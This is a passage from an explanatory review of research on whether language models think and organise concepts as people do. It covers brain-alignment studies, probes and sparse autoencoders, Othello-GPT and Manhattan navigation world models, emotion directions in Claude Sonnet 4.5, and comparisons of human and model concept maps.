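The scans might have helped the model only by revealing the answers. Participants pressed one of two buttons, and the areas that Xiao and colleagues used include the precentral gyrus, which helps control hand movements. To test this, they replaced the scans with patterns built from the correct answers, which helped less. The scans therefore seem to contain other information that is useful to a model. This doesn't show that the model reasons as the participants did, because the information could improve its answers without making it think like them.

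### New uses for a kite

Unlike deduction, much human thinking has no right answer. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of 170 people who had tried to think of original uses for everyday objects. One participant suggested writing on a kite. For comparison, participants also named typical properties of objects, such as a kite being rectangular. The researchers excluded eight people, mostly for problems with their responses or scans.

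They compared the scans with 24 models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, using representational similarity analysis, as Fodor and colleagues had done with sentences. They focused on two networks that other researchers have linked to creativity, the default mode network and the frontoparietal network.

Larger models matched the default mode network better (a correlation of 0.55 between size and match), and so did models that produced more original ideas (0.52). Neither relationship appeared when people were naming ordinary properties, or in a network that mainly handles movement and touch. Further checks supported the result for size. The result for originality was less reliable, since removing the smallest model reduced the correlation to 0.40, and a correlation based only on the models' rankings was 0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

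The better match in larger models may not reflect creativity. In most comparisons, models matched people's brain activity about as well when people were naming an object's properties as when they were inventing uses for it. The relationships were also clearest just after the models had processed the instructions, before they had produced any ideas, and weakened once the models started writing, except within the Gemma family. These results fit the idea that larger models represent the object and the task more as people do, but they provide little evidence about how models or people come up with original uses.

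Post-training also seemed to affect how well models matched brain activity. Ismayilzada and colleagues divided participants' responses into more and less creative groups. A version of Llama trained for creativity matched the brain activity behind the more creative responses, but did not reliably match the activity behind the less creative ones. A version trained on written reasoning had a negative match with the activity behind the more creative responses. This did not appear in a similar Qwen model, and the versions differed in more than one way, so it is too early to conclude that training models to reason makes them less like creative people.

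### Could language do more of the thinking?

In *Language and Thought* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild accepts that people can reason without language but argues that it makes some reasoning much easier. He offers the history of AI as evidence. Systems trained without language can play Go or recognise faces, but in his view only systems trained extensively on language can reason across subjects as different as physics, numbers and other people's motives.

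His explanation is that language leaves out most of what doesn't matter. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store. A low-quality 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million bits, most of them recording things like the colour of the pavement. A system that predicts what happens next from the video has to consider far more possibilities than one that reads the sentence, which can directly predict whether you'll walk home.

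Pinker had argued that the brain doesn't need such compression for its own thoughts, because its parts can exchange huge amounts of information. Rothschild replies that compression also makes it easier to draw conclusions, however fast the connections are. If so, the efficiency that Fedorenko and colleagues take as evidence that language is for communication could equally be evidence that it helps us think. Research on number gives Rothschild's view some support, because people seem to need counting words or other symbols to grasp exact quantities above three.

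Models are less clear support for Rothschild's view, because people did much of the thinking when they wrote the text that models learn from. A person who writes that your bicycle has been stolen has had to notice the theft, recognise the bicycle and decide that you would want to know. Rothschild acknowledges that models receive such abstractions ready-made, while people learn many of them without language. The success of models may therefore show how much human thinking goes into text, as well as how useful language is for thinking.

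It is also unclear how much models think *in* language. Between reading one word and producing the next, a model works with lists of numbers that need not correspond to words. A chain of thought is a better example of thinking in language, because the model writes down an intermediate result and then uses it. In a note added in 2026, Rothschild says that the success of reasoning models supports his conclusions.

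Rothschild and Fedorenko could both be largely right, because language might be enough for a machine to learn to reason even though people can reason without it. Models would then have gained some human abilities in a different way from people, which would give us no reason to expect them to use the same steps as people do. Rothschild says his claim about AI would be false if a system trained only on video learned to predict events in ways that showed a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's goals.

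## Whether transformers contain concepts

Predicting brain activity from a whole layer of activations doesn't show what any part of that layer stands for. To find out whether a model has a concept of bears, researchers have to look for a pattern in its activations that goes with bears, and then work out what the model does with it. The pattern should pass four tests:

1. Researchers can read it from the activations, including for text they didn't use to find it.
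2. It responds to the same thing in different wordings and, ideally, in different languages.
3. Changing it changes the model's output as they predicted.
4. The model uses it in new situations.

A pattern that tracks only the word "bear" is easy to read, but it would miss "grizzly" and respond to "I can't bear the noise".

### Bears and deer in two dimensions

Suppose a tiny model turns each text into just two numbers:

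| The text is about | First number | Second number | Sum | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bear in a forest | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| a bear in a town | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| a deer in a forest | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| a deer in a town | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Neither number alone is enough to tell bears from deer. The first is 2 for both a bear in a town and a deer in a forest, and the second is 1 for both a bear in a forest and a deer in a town. Their sum separates bears from deer perfectly. On a graph, the sum grows fastest as you move equally far right and up, so researchers would say that this model represents bears, as opposed to deer, by the direction (1, 1).

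A probe learns such a direction from labelled examples. Researchers run the texts through the model, save the activations of one layer, and fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for bears and low for deer. Here, weights of 1 and 1 with a cut-off of 3 sort all four texts correctly. Researchers can also find the direction without fitting anything, by subtracting the average for deer, (1, 0), from the average for bears, (3, 2). The result is (2, 2), which points the same way as the weights.

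An intervention then tests whether the model uses the direction. Adding (2, 2) to the numbers for a deer in a town changes them from (0, 1) to (2, 3), the numbers for a bear in a town. If the text ends with a question about what to do, and the model's advice changes from taking a photograph to going indoors, the model was using that direction. The advice should still suit a town, because the last column, which goes with the setting, stays at −1. If the later layers don't use the sum, the advice won't change, however accurate the probe is.

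Two numbers can even represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction on a clock face, at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. If only the 12 o'clock concept is active, with a strength of 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing the negative values with zero gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If two concepts are active at once, each measures 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three are active, they cancel out. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a layer represent more concepts than it has numbers, as long as only a few are active at once.

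A probe can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *z*, most of it zeros, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list. In the standard form, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies to a network trained on brain recordings, the two steps are:

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

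x̂ = W₂z + b₁

W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, b₁ and b₂ are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the copy x̂ as close as possible to *x* while allowing only a few non-zero entries in *z*, for example by keeping only the 32 largest. Each entry in *z* is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W₂ gives its direction. Researchers or another language model then label each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

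### A board inside a list of moves

The story of the crow that calls out Othello moves is based on a real experiment. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello for *Emergent World Representations* because a player can't tell which moves are legal without knowing where the discs are and what colour they are. Players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can alter squares all over the board.

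Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer Transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game as a list of squares, such as A4 and H6, with no board or rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they trained another copy on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

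The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe, a small network with two layers, misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. A two-layer probe can do some computation of its own, so it might have worked out the board from the list of moves without relying on Othello-GPT's own computation. But the same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent of squares when trained on the activations of an untrained network, which also carry information about the moves. The trained network must therefore have done most of the computation needed to track the board.

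Linear probes, which look for a single direction, had high error rates, above 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that those probes used the wrong categories. The network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. A direction that means "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next, so no fixed direction could stand for black. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for the colours.

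Li and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board. In 1,000 positions, they changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc, then ran the remaining layers. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. On average, 0.12 predictions per position were wrong or missing, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked just as well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have learned its responses to those boards from games. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a direction to the activations, as with the deer that became a bear.

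The network seems to use some shortcuts as well as its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often finished computing the legal moves in an earlier layer than the board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions as expected in late positions.

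### Maps of Manhattan

Legal moves alone would have been much weaker evidence. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an extreme example, a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 discs tall, in which the players carry on until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are so rarely full.

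To test whether this happens in practice, Vafa and colleagues trained Transformers on taxi directions in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each ride had a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as north or south-west. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on the routes that were shortest after they randomly altered the length of each street, and a third on random walks. All three networks almost always produced legal turns. On new rides, the first network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

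Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination can take the same turns, whichever routes brought them there. A network with a coherent map should therefore allow the same continuations after both routes. On this test, where 1 is a perfect score, the networks trained on shortest and altered routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The altered-routes network also coped badly with detours. Replacing 1 per cent of turns with the legal turn it rated least likely cut the share of valid rides from 96 to 64 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent cut it to 4 per cent, even though a valid way to the destination always remained.

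Vafa and colleagues also drew a map of Manhattan from the random-walk network's rides. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To test whether a few mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct rides at the network's error rate and drew a map from those. This second map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

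In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reach a different conclusion about that network. They found a direction for each intersection by averaging the network's activations over rides that had reached it and subtracting the overall average. Using these directions, they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections at least nine times out of ten. They then "teleported" the taxi. When it was one move from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its current intersection from the activations and added the direction for another intersection, from which a different move would reach the same destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network produced the right move for the new intersection in more than half of the trials.

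To test whether the network's map included streets, Beckmann and colleagues put the direction for one corner into the activations, gave the network a move, and checked which other corner's direction grew most. It was the correct next corner for 77 per cent of streets. The network also had what they call a goal compass, a set of directions that tracked the bearing of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi kept to legal streets but rarely reached distant destinations.

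They trace the network's mistakes to superposition. Its thousands of intersections share a small part of the activations, much like the three concepts on the clock face. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can become the strongest. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not where the taxi is. Unlike random slips, these errors are spread unevenly, which may be why they produced such a strange map.

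The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, but success with detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent.

They also examined the other two networks. They could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the shortest-routes network and 17 per cent in the altered-routes network, though both had a goal compass. These results support Vafa and colleagues. In a city laid out mostly as a grid, a network can apparently plan excellent journeys using a sense of direction and some knowledge of common routes, without much of a map. But failing to handle a detour doesn't prove that a network has no map.

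### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could learn a law of nature. They trained a Transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it did so almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to output the force of gravity on each planet. According to Newton, that force is

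F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of predictions. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One of them made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance at all. When they applied the same search to a predictor that had been given the true masses, positions and speeds, it found Newton's law every time.

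The network could predict orbits without representing forces, since Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. In these simulations, the planets didn't pull on one another, so ellipses were enough. The test may also have been harsher than it looks, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. The network therefore had little chance to learn the planets' masses, and without them it couldn't get the force right. That doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out the distance, which the network could work out from the positions.

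The same study tested Othello networks on new tasks. It gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on a small number of labelled games. If a network learns in terms of the board, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a Transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 on this, and one without that training scored 0.71. In another test, the study trained networks to output the whole board. When they got the board wrong, its legal moves were often the same as the correct board's.

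This is compatible with the earlier experiments in which editing the board changed the moves, because a network can use a representation for one purpose and not for another. Othello-GPT uses the board to find legal moves, even in positions no game could reach, but similar networks didn't use it to learn other things that might depend on the position. By contrast, a person who has a board in mind can usually say which colour has more discs, even if nobody has asked her before.

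### Features in large language models

Researchers can check a model for each of Othello's 64 squares, but nobody can list in advance every concept a large language model might have. Sparse autoencoders are useful here because they can find features without such a list. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used them to find features in a Claude model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Forcing that feature to a high value made Claude bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In 2025, they asked a later Claude model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that some of the same features were involved in all three. This is direct evidence that languages can share a representation, though only for a few simple words.

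Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show why a plausible label isn't enough. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. They scored the features with a common two-step method. First, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. Then a language model uses the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

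In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The random copies therefore probably passed on patterns already in the text, since even a network with random settings treats "bridge" differently from "bear" and does so the same way each time.

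In the random copies, most features responded to one word or a few, in early and late layers alike. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as they should if they stand for something more abstract. Heap and colleagues' results are a serious problem for treating every well-labelled feature as a concept, but less of a problem for treating a feature as one if it also meets Beckmann and Queloz's conditions about wording and use.

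### Fear and a dose of painkillers

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these tests to one set of emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the activations for that emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that were also common in neutral text.

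These directions responded to situations as well as to words. A message about a daughter's first steps activated "happy", and one about an eviction notice activated "desperate", although neither named the emotion. In a more careful test, a user wrote cheerfully that the painkiller Tylenol had taken away all her pain, and asked for help getting more. Raising the dose in her message from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000 increased the activation of "terrified" in the later layers. Since only one digit had changed and the user still sounded happy, the model must have combined the number with what it had learned about the drug.

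Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the directions track whichever emotion matters for the words coming next, rather than simply recording how the user feels. The "loving" direction was active for all 12 situations in one test, including a break-in, probably because the model was about to write a sympathetic reply. Activations just before the reply predicted its emotion better (a correlation of 0.87) than activations at the end of the user's message (0.59). The researchers stress that the directions may work very differently from human emotion.

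To test whether the emotions affected the model's choices, the researchers had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, such as formatting data or helping someone defraud elderly people. They used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. They then added an emotion's direction to the model's activations while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, if two activities started with equal ratings and one gained 212 points, the model would choose that one about 77 per cent of the time. Across the 35 emotions they tested, the effects correlated strongly (0.85) with those predicted from the model's activations before any intervention.

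Adding the "hostile" direction might change how the model understands an activity rather than how much it prefers it. Either way, a direction found in stories about fictional characters predictably affected the model's behavior on a quite different kind of task. The Othello networks' representations of the board had shown no such effect across tasks.

There was less evidence about languages, and it is at most a hint. Sofroniew and colleagues list the tokens each direction makes more likely, and the top five for "surprised" include fragments of English words and one Chinese character, which means shaking or shock.

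The researchers also tested whether the model keeps a constant record of what a speaker feels, even when she hides it or talks about something else. They trained a probe on dialogues with 15 emotions and tested it on dialogues they had held back. It picked the right emotion between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But in a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had hardly any emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. Testing a probe on new examples from the same source therefore isn't enough to show that it has found a general concept.

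### From small models to large ones

The evidence is uneven, and it depends on the concept as well as on the model.

| Representation | Can researchers read it? | Does it cover different wordings or routes? | Does changing it change the output? | Does the model use it in new situations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board, random games | Yes | Yes, across different orders of moves | Yes | In new positions, but hardly in new tasks |
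| Manhattan, random walks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, but less reliably on long rides |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | For few intersections | Mostly not | For few intersections | No, detours defeat it |
| Gravity, from orbits | Tested only by further training | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes for wordings, little evidence for languages | Yes | Yes, in the tasks tried |

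Large language models resemble the small Othello models more in design than in training. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on one particular network. But these models also learned from lists of moves. Nearly every prediction in Othello depends on the board, whereas few words of ordinary text depend on a mistaken belief like Anna's, so training on prose rewards such a precise record much less.

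The variety of the training data also seems to matter. The altered-routes network formed a much poorer map than the random-walk network, though they were the same size. It had 31 million rides to learn from and the random-walk network had 91 million, which may explain some of the difference. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games recognised when different openings led to the same board. One trained on championship games mostly didn't, though it had far fewer games to learn from. Good players and drivers avoid most of the situations from which a network could learn the rest of the board or the map. People also write with a purpose, so a language model could have similar gaps, but a vast collection of text contains far more odd situations and mistakes than a set of shortest routes.

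Vafa and colleagues looked for such gaps by giving eight large language models, all now several generations old, puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined who sat where. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored 0.21 on this test, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. These scores are poor evidence of a single, stable representation of the seating. But given the dispute over the taxi network, it would be unwise to conclude from answers alone that the models had no such representation.

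Li and colleagues could delete a quarter of all Othello games from the training data and see what the network did without them. Deleting every story about fear from a large model's training text would be impractical, and better probes won't solve that problem. Researchers can show that the direction for fear works in text very different from the stories they used to find it, but it's much harder to show that it works in text unlike anything the model was trained on.

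## Whether models organise concepts as people do

Two people who know what a tomato is may still group it differently. A cook might put it with peppers and a botanist with grapes. Similarly, a model could have a concept of every common object and still group those objects in ways people would find strange. These groupings affect thinking because what you infer about an unfamiliar thing depends on what you think it resembles.

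### From odd ones out to a map

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. In the data for *Centaur*, one participant saw a ladle, a water bottle and a pug, and picked the pug. Participants aren't told which properties to compare, so the third object sets the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that a person might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine.

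Researchers can turn many such choices into a map of concepts. A program gives each object a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the map, and adjusts them until they predict the choices as well as possible. Here are some invented numbers:

| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| milk | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| wine | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 3 |

To compare two objects, you multiply their numbers in each column and add up the results. Tomato and milk score 2 × 1 = 2, while each scores 0 with the table, so the table is the odd one out. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine score 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, while the tomato scores 2 with either, so the tomato becomes the odd one out. The same numbers predict both choices. Researchers name each column only after the program has produced the numbers, by looking at the objects with the highest numbers in it.

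*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared maps of 1,854 objects from people and two models. The human map came from 4.7 million choices by 12,340 online participants looking at photographs. These choices covered less than half a per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of objects. The researchers collected about as many choices from each model. ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't take images, so it received names and short descriptions of the objects, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. Both models are now several generations old.

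All three maps have 66 dimensions only because Du and colleagues chose that number to match the human map. More informatively, the researchers could easily give a single label, such as "animal-related", to 60 of the text model's dimensions, 57 of the image model's and 62 of the human map's. They couldn't interpret the results when they applied the same method to random representations, so the method doesn't create interpretable dimensions by itself.

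Thirty-one of the text model's dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, compared with 42 of the image model's. People had dimensions for red, white, black and several shapes. The text model had none for colour or shape, and the image model had some for shape but none for particular colours. The models also split some groups more finely than people did, for example by separating vegetables from other food.

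However, the people and Gemini saw photographs, while ChatGPT read general descriptions with little information about colour, so it had little basis for grouping things by colour. When Du and colleagues used descriptions of the individual photographs, the text model's choices became more like people's. The comparison therefore doesn't separate what the models had learned from the information they were given during the test.

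The researchers also compared the maps with fMRI scans of four people looking at photographs of natural scenes. They used representational similarity analysis, which compares two tables of similarities. The text model's map matched brain activity about 60 per cent as well as the human map did, and the image model's about 85 per cent as well. When they used encoding models instead, the text model's map did 90 per cent as well as the human map, and the image model's did nearly as well as the human map. The match was strongest in areas that respond to scenes, bodies and faces. A map that only separated people, places and food would probably also match brain activity to some extent.

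A model's answers and its activations can give different pictures of how it organises concepts. Du and colleagues used both to measure the similarity between concepts in two open models. The two measures correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and only 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also takes images. Qwen2-VL's choices matched people's similarity judgements better than its activations did (0.70 against 0.42), though for Llama the difference was very small. A model's answers may therefore resemble people's more closely than its internal arrangement of concepts does.

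The task also matters. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared maps from three tasks: listing an object's features, judging triplets and rating pairs. People's maps agreed closely with one another, but the models' depended more on the task. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* reports that two newer models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the similarity of pairs much as people did but had trouble reproducing differences between individuals.

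### Smelling a flower and kicking a ball

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini) rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales measured general properties, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body. A flower might get a high rating for smell and a low one for the torso.

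People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers tested whether a model matched a person's ratings less closely than another person did. In 16 of 28 comparisons on general properties, they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. The pattern hardly changed when they adjusted for how concrete each word was, so the models' difficulty isn't confined to words for physical things.

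Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. More training text could fill the gap if the first explanation is right, but under the second there would be a limit to what models could learn from text.

Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images as well as text, improved on the older text-only models most on the properties closely linked to vision. How closely a property was linked to vision explained about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 26 per cent between PaLM and Gemini. GPT-4 probably also had other advantages, because it improved on taste too, and pictures of food show little about how it tastes. On taste, GPT-4's agreement with people differed from people's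 agreement with one another by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 2.79 for GPT-3.5.

People blind from birth show how much language can teach about the senses. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review, reports that their knowledge of concepts strongly resembles sighted people's, even for things people usually learn about by seeing. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that they also learn consistent colour associations through language. They agree with sighted people more about the colours of natural things, like bananas, and of objects whose colour has a purpose, like stop signs, than about those of other manufactured objects. That makes sense, because a stop sign has to be easy to notice, while a mug's use doesn't determine its colour.

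Language models learn some of the same things as people. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* describes research in which probes recovered the coordinates of colours from the activations of a model given only colour words. Such results support a point in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*. Discussing Xu and colleagues' study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) argue that if language already carries a lot of sensory information, there is no sharp line between what we learn from words and what we learn from the senses.

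But blind people still have their other senses. Someone who has never seen a banana may have peeled and eaten hundreds of them, and can connect what she hears about yellow to something she knows by touch, smell and taste. Her knowledge of colour shows that language can make up for one missing sense, but not that it could replace all of them.

Ratings may also make models look more human than other tests do. In Xu and colleagues' example prompt, the model had to estimate how exciting *human beings* think each word is. A model can correctly rate how much people experience flowers by smell even if smell plays little part in how it uses the concept. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 newer models had to supply their own properties for abstract concepts. Their answers differed from people's by a large and consistent margin, although the paper cites other research in which models' ratings of emotional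 and sensory properties came close to people's.

### Robins, penguins and tidy categories

For most people, a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether models reflect both the categories and such differences within them. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s and compared them with the internal representations of more than 40 models.

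Researchers sorted each model's representations into groups and compared these with human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. Larger models did not always score higher. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating some models 100 times larger. Even fixed word vectors came close to the larger models' best scores.

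Models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the representation of each item, such as "robin", was to that of its category, such as "bird". For most models that predict the next word, this closeness correlated with people's typicality ratings at less than 0.15. The main test used the lists of numbers that enter a model's first layer, before any processing, which seems a poor place to look for a subtle distinction. But the match was even weaker in the layers that separated the categories best.

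Shani and colleagues also claim that models compress their categories more tightly than people do. They give each way of grouping the items a score:

L = I(X; C) + β × D

I(X; C) is the number of bits you learn about which item you have when someone tells you its group. D is the average squared distance between each item's representation and the centre of its group. β, which they set to 1, is the weight on D. A lower score means a more efficient grouping.

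Suppose a model represents four animals as points on a line: a robin at 1, a dog at 3, a penguin at 6 and a seal at 8. If the animals are sorted into two pairs, knowing which pair an animal is in narrows four possibilities to two, which is 1 bit of information.

| Grouping | I(X; C) | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (robin, penguin) and mammals (dog, seal) | 1 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| Land (robin, dog) and sea (penguin, seal) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

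The second grouping looks far more efficient, but only because animals that live in the same place are close together in this model's space. Shani and colleagues measured D in each model's own space and formed the model's groups with a method designed to keep these distances small, so human categories were almost bound to score worse. In a space built from people's judgements, such as the odd-one-out map, the result might be reversed. We therefore can't conclude from the score that people have richer or less compressed concepts. The results on typicality are better evidence of a difference between people and models.

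### What makes a model's map more human

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) looked for features of a model's design and training that predict how closely its map resembles people's. They asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about a set of 128 objects. For each question, the model chose which of two objects was more similar to a third. They made a map from each model's answers, then rotated, shifted and scaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible.

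The strongest predictor was training to follow instructions. Ordinary post-training made models slightly worse at predicting people's choices in experiments, but predicting whether someone will gamble is a different task from judging that a ladle is more like a bottle than a pug. Instruction training may also just make a model better at answering the question, since a model that often misunderstands the task will produce a poor map, however human its concepts are.

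Models with wider layers also tended to match people more closely. So did larger models, but total size made no further difference once the researchers accounted for other features. Training on images gave no advantage and was associated with a slightly worse match after the same adjustments, though few of the models had received it. Studdiford and colleagues tested every model with words alone, so their finding doesn't contradict Du and colleagues' result. Gemini may have matched people better because it was shown the objects during the test.

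Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge that all these results are correlations. To find out what causes a closer match, they would need to train models that differ in only one respect.

### Copying people or converging on the world

Models could have learned to group things as people do because people wrote their training text. If writers keep mentioning forks with spoons, a model will tend to put them together. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* found that models organise concepts in ways strikingly similar to human-compiled knowledge bases such as WikiData, and suggests that the models picked up this shared knowledge from raw text. Studdiford and colleagues' results for fastText, a small system of fixed word vectors, also support this explanation. Its map was notably close to people's, so a model must be able to learn much of the human scheme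 from fairly simple patterns in which words people use together.

The other explanation is that any good learner will organise concepts in much the same way because it is learning about the same world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. As López-Cardona and colleagues explain it, pictures, text and sounds are all partial views of one underlying reality. Fewer ways of representing the world work for a thousand tasks than for one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. Models should therefore become more alike as they become more capable, and perhaps more like the brain, which faces the same problem.

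If the hypothesis is right, better models should have more human-like maps of concepts. The evidence for this is mixed. Among the open models Studdiford and colleagues tested, those that scored higher on a set of difficult general tests tended to match people better, with a correlation of 0.74. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 90.9 on those tests, matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a similar limit in how well models match brain recordings. Models trained on only 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions, and further improvement in predicting text didn't improve the match.

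*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* cites evidence that language models' representations of captions match the brain activity of people looking at the corresponding pictures. Models and brains could have converged on the same way of organising concepts, but the models could also have copied it from people, since the captions were written by people who had seen and sorted the things in the pictures. More results from models trained on human text will probably be open to the same two explanations.

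Languages that divide the world differently could help to distinguish between the explanations. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for light and dark blue. Suppose Russian and English speakers made reliably different odd-one-out choices about blue things, and researchers trained one series of models only on Russian and another only on English. If models copy the way people organise concepts, each series should make choices more like those of people who speak its training language as the models improve. If models converge on the structure of the world itself, the difference between the two series should shrink.

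A more decisive test would use a learner that had never encountered human language or labels. If it still grouped objects as people do, it couldn't have copied the scheme from text. Du and colleagues took a small step in this direction by applying their method to SimCLR, a network that learns from pictures alone. They found hardly any dimensions based on what things are rather than how they look. This is only weak evidence against the idea that any learner will arrive at human concepts, because a still picture of a ladle doesn't show that people use it to serve soup. A fairer test would train a network on years of video, sound and touch, without captions or speech, then ask it to choose between the ladle, the water bottle and the pug.

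## How models carry out a task and how they say they did it

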